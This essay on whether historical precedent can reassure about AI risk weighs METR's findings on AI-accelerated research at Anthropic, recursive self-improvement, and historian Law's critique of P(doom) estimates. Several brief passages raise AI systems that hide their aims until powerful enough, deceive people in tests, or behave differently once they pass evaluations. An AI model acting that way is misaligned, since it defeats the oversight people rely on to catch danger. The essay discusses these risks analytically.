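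It is reasonable to be suspicious of claims that "this time is different", because people can use them as an excuse not to check the historical record. But some differences are real, and they can be tested in the same way as analogies, by asking whether the reassuring outcomes of the past depended on something that AI changes. One possibility is that they depended on having time to adapt. Societies had decades to adjust to electricity and computers, and they may have less time if AI speeds up its own development.

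There is now some evidence that it does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest arithmetic, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

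On the main benchmark measure, the rate is 1.9 times the old one, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR also discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question here, how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

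A sceptic can reply that even this has precedents. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and nobody lost control of them as a result. But the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose that a 60% increase in the pace of research improves AI enough to add another 30%, which then adds 15%, and so on. The total passes 100%, a doubling, but never exceeds 120%. If each increase instead led to another as large as itself, the total would have no limit. Research would double in speed in both cases, so observing a doubling doesn't show which is happening.

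The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the alarming view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. Mowshowitz stresses METR's conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and says that a "naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. An extrapolation from about a year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence about where the process ends, but it still makes the computer-design precedent much less comforting.

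METR measured what the models can do, not how fast hospitals or courts adopt them. People who expect AI to spread slowly could accept all of METR's figures and still be right about most of the economy. Their argument is less reassuring about dangers inside an AI company, where a model could do harm before anyone sells it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

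Human extinction raises a separate problem for arguments from precedent, because no surviving society can have a record of it. If 20 inventions had each carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Historians would exist only if humanity survived, and they would see 20 feared inventions and no extinctions, just as they would if the inventions had been harmless. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from having survived, but a count of past extinctions can't settle the matter, because any surviving society would count zero.

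The historical record is more useful for judging the risk of smaller disasters than of extinction. Röhrlich notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear war would mean, and that there is no similar testimony about the existential threat from AI. If an invention had killed a tenth of humanity, survivors would have recorded it, so the absence of any such record is evidence about disasters of that size. Extending that evidence to extinction requires assuming that a technology able to kill everyone would probably cause lesser disasters first. Nuclear weapons did, but an AI system that hid its aims until it was powerful enough to succeed might not.

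## Law's position between dismissal and alarm, and the role of historians

Law agrees that there are no past human extinctions to count. On 27 February 2026, in the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, he argued that P(doom) figures therefore describe only the state of mind of the people who give them. He criticised high and low figures alike, but told readers they "should not take from this essay that AI risk is unworthy of attention".

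Law belongs to neither the dismissive camp nor the alarmed one. His reason is about evidence, and he gives no estimate of how dangerous AI is. A reader could accept nearly all of the essay and be either very frightened of AI or hardly worried.

### Earlier statements

Law's earlier comments are mostly about a different dispute. In *The coming AI ‘culture war’*, a column that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published on 28 May 2023, he discussed how companies should release programs that generate images. Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, had asked the White House to act against Stable Diffusion, whose maker let anyone download the model's weights and did little to stop violent or sexual images. OpenAI filtered what people could make with its rival program, DALL-E 2, and kept the weights to itself.

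Law described one group of researchers who wanted controlled access so they could learn from misuse, and a more "libertarian" group who wanted to publish weights so outsiders could examine and build on them. He asked for good-faith dialogue to find "the middle ground between polarized perspectives", but didn't say what it was. His suggested "third way", paying more attention to the people who use these systems, is sensible but doesn't settle whether a company should publish its weights.

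The column doesn't mention extinction. Eshoo sent her letter in September 2022, so Law may have written much of the column before ChatGPT came out that November. He did write that "real safety concerns matter right now" and that the potential for harm would grow as systems became more sophisticated, so he didn't hold the most relaxed version of the dismissive view.

On 3 January 2024 Law appeared in *Ep 56* of the podcast *Bretton Goods*. The host's notes list a debate with Law about regulating open-source AI, then the topic of being humble about regulation. The notes don't make clear who argued for humility, or how far. The usual argument is that nobody can foresee which uses of a new technology will matter, so early rules may deal with the wrong ones and then be hard to repeal. But a government that leaves companies alone is also guessing, so this argument may favour the dismissive camp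 less than it seems to. A company can't recall model weights once it has published them, so a humble regulator might ask it to wait before publishing.

By 2026 Law was recommending something similar in his own name. He wanted institutions to fund several approaches, set thresholds for observable harm, look for "the cheapest reversible interventions" and demand results before spending more. His tone was sharper than in 2023 and his subject was different, but the later essay doesn't contradict the column.

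### The case against P(doom)

Law begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six. Anyone could repeat Graunt's sums and test his result against the next year's records. Law thinks P(doom) estimates can't be checked in either way. He quotes estimates of 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen, 10–20% from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 95–100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent member of the alarmed camp. Law writes that if cardiologists disagreed this much about the same scans, we would start to doubt the cardiologists.

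Law also distinguishes between "proximate" and "ultimate" estimates. With COVID, hospitalisation rates were proximate and the share of infected people who died was ultimate. Epidemiologists had models connecting the two and could check them against actual deaths. With AI, researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives people in a test or how often a safety technique fails. But they have no tested model for estimating the chance of extinction from those results, and that chance would also depend on factors such as how governments react.

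Good forecasters can't easily fill this gap. Law accepts that when the best of them give events a 17% chance, the events happen about 17% of the time. But that record comes from hundreds of short-range questions with similar past cases, so it is weak evidence of how well they judge a single unprecedented event. Law also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that the problem of choosing a reference class affects every interpretation of probability, including the view that a probability is just a degree of belief. Extinction by AI could count as a technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and Law sees no principled way to choose among them.

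Law goes too far when he writes that no outcome could settle a disagreement between two such figures. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2035 and another gives 5%. If people are still alive in 2036, the evidence will favour the second person by 19 to 1, because they gave survival a 95% chance and the first person gave it 5%. A single event can't test any probability much more strongly than that. Law's objection is stronger against moderate figures. Survival would favour someone who said 1% over someone who said 14%, the average Law quotes from surveys of AI researchers, by only 0.99 to 0.86, or about 1.15 to 1. If a figure has no date attached, survival to a given year can't count against it even that much.

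Law also understates what the degree-of-belief view requires. He says a person's beliefs need only be consistent with each other, but most of the view's defenders also expect people to change their beliefs as evidence comes in. Say someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI would be catastrophic, or odds of 1 to 4. A safety test then gives a result that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 2 to 4, and the probability rises to 33%. So safety research, the kind of work Law wants more of, can change P(doom). But justifying the claim that the result is twice as likely would require the model Law says is missing.

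His objection to Andreessen is weaker. He calls an estimate of 0% "a logical impossibility", because nobody can rule out something that has never been tested. Andreessen could raise his estimate to 0.01%, which would meet the objection and leave him just as dismissive.

Law worries mainly about how people use probability estimates. If someone multiplies even a tiny probability by the value of everyone's life, the result can outweigh every other cause. Law says the funder Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare. Some people think a rough number is better than none. Law replies that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an official probability of the next pandemic. That comparison supports him less than he suggests, because there have been enough pandemics for officials to know roughly how often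 to expect one.

### How each camp could answer

The alarmed camp can argue that a reference class isn't necessary. A commenter on *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines people who have never seen a giant meteor hit a planet but know a lot of physics and geology. They could still work out what would happen. They might get the answer wrong, but it is knowable in principle. The commenter thinks people can likewise learn a lot about AI catastrophe from algorithms, economics and geopolitics.

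This is a good reply to the claim that we can't reason about unprecedented events, but a weaker defence of the actual numbers. Physicists can fire small projectiles at targets and scale up the results using well-tested laws, whereas nobody has comparable laws for extrapolating from a deceptive chatbot to the end of humanity. The commenter also says an "ideal reasoner" would have enough information to overcome any starting bias. Real experts have much of the same information and still disagree almost as widely as possible.

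Sceptics about sudden catastrophe could accept most of Law's essay. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses accidents and misuse and calls for societies to become more resilient. It also argues that societies can expect time to adapt because adoption is slow. Law's advice to watch for observable harm and change course depends on having that time, but he doesn't argue that we will.

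The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. It argues that the pair look only at the most conservative users, such as hospitals, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It describes a chatbot, apparently Elon Musk's Grok, that was offline only briefly after going wrong, after which millions of people went back to treating it as an oracle. It also argues that the debate of the 2010s centred on tools for predicting reoffending and illness because those were among the few areas where the simple programs of the time seemed useful. If so, these tools are a poor reference class for language models.

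*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also says that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about how well AI would forecast events and persuade people have already failed or soon will. This is the kind of criticism Law asks for, because the predictions were specific enough to fail. But AI could become excellent at forecasting elections without becoming more likely to kill everyone.

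Law's thresholds and reversible measures could come too late if an AI hid its aims. But the research he admires includes tests of whether models that pass safety evaluations behave differently when conditions change, and his approach depends heavily on those tests being good.

### Whether the position follows from his history

Law's case against P(doom) is mostly philosophy. The argument would hold without Graunt, who illustrates what a checkable number looks like, or the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. *The Last Temptation of Claude*, which Law published two weeks earlier, also opens with an episode from the history of science. In 1972 researchers at Stanford offered children one marshmallow now or two later, and the children who waited seemed to do better in life. Law notes that journalists and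 popular psychologists loved the finding and that it didn't hold up.

Law approaches these examples as he does his academic work. In his research on Bell Labs, he asked how an error rate came to seem so impressive, and he now asks the same about a 14% chance of extinction. But a historian who asks such questions could come to a different view. Hinton's figure might be an honest way of saying that he is worried, in which case the right response would be to ask him why.

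Law's argument about reference classes also limits what he can conclude from history. If there is no principled way to decide which class of events human extinction from AI belongs to, then the failed scares that Pessimists Archive collects can't show that the risk is low, and James Miller's precedents can't show that it is high. Law's position between dismissal and alarm is compatible with his historical method but doesn't follow from it.

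Law's position between the camps does not make him more likely to be right. He makes a similar point about the average of 14%, which looks more reasonable than the extremes but is calculated from numbers nobody has tested. His 2023 call for a middle ground has the same weakness, because one of the two groups might have been right about publishing weights.

### His former employer

Law's years at DeepMind are a reason to check his claims, but it is hard to say which way they would bias him. AI companies might like an essay advising governments to ignore frightening numbers. But DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Law had left the company by the time he wrote *Not Even Wrong*, and readers can check its arguments about probability without trusting him.

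His employment matters more where he relies on judgement. The 2023 column discusses whether companies should control access to their models, a question in which DeepMind had a commercial interest. The byline mentions only his Cambridge centre, but it isn't clear whether he had joined DeepMind by then, and the column is fairly even-handed in any case. His 2026 advice puts a lot of trust in safety researchers, many of whom work for AI companies, as do several fellows of the Cosmos Institute.

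### What historians can contribute

None of these essays sets out a programme for historians, so the best guide to their role is Law's own work. He explains what past claims meant, and he and Lewis Ho looked for parts of an old institution that might be worth borrowing. By his own argument, a historian can't supply a probability of extinction.

He is bolder in Form Ventures' *Why "philosopher builders" are crucial in the AI era*, an undated interview, and less careful than he and Ho were with the nuclear analogy. He says that ideas from Locke, Montesquieu and Adam Smith became the basis of constitutions and legal codes "within a generation or two", and that philosophers could now shape AI systems similarly. He gives Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, as an early sign. But "a generation or two" is too short for Locke, who published his *Two Treatises*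 in 1689, nearly a century before the US Constitution. Elected conventions also had to ratify that constitution, whereas a company can rewrite its model's principles whenever it likes.

Verity Harding, who also used to work at DeepMind, puts politics first. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) looks for lessons in the space race, the internet and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and in a podcast from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2024) she and other guests discussed what regulators could learn from IVF. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed in 1984 that scientists should not keep embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. The case is encouraging because people with deep moral disagreements settled on a rule and the research continued. But they had twelve years to do it, and nobody has found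 a limit for AI that is as simple to check as a number of days.

The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* considers Harding's book alongside Waqar Zaidi's history of attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control between 1920 and 1950. Reading the two together helps counter presentism in the everyday sense, since both deal with people who had to govern a powerful new technology. Zaidi's history also tempers Harding's optimism, because the period it covers ended with the atomic bomb under national control.

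Some historians draw firmer lessons than Law does. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Aidinoff and Kaiser discuss early nuclear weapons, 1970s biotechnology and the polygraph, and conclude that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough" to earn public trust. Although three cases can't establish "never", they do suggest a gap in Law's essay, which explains how researchers should test their claims but not who should make a company act on the results.

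In an interview with The Bowdoin Orient (2026), a professor doubted that eloquent warnings alone could halt AI, and compared them with failed attempts to scare people into acting on climate change. Asked what has worked, the professor named the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, the 1972 US ban on the pesticide DDT and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, and pointed out that all three involved making people aware of the danger. In each case scientists could also measure some of the damage, which fits Law's preference for claims that evidence can correct. These examples are less reassuring for anyone who fears a catastrophe that does no measurable damage beforehand.

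*The History of Technology is Most Relevant* describes history as "practically non-existent" in public talk about AI. It seems more accurate to say that historians are missing, since both camps cite the past all the time. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog hope that a properly researched history of machine learning could help settle disputes in the field without taking sides. It could certainly correct mistakes about what Minsky promised or what the biologists at Asilomar agreed to, but people who accepted every correction could still disagree about whether a machine much cleverer than they are would leave them alone.
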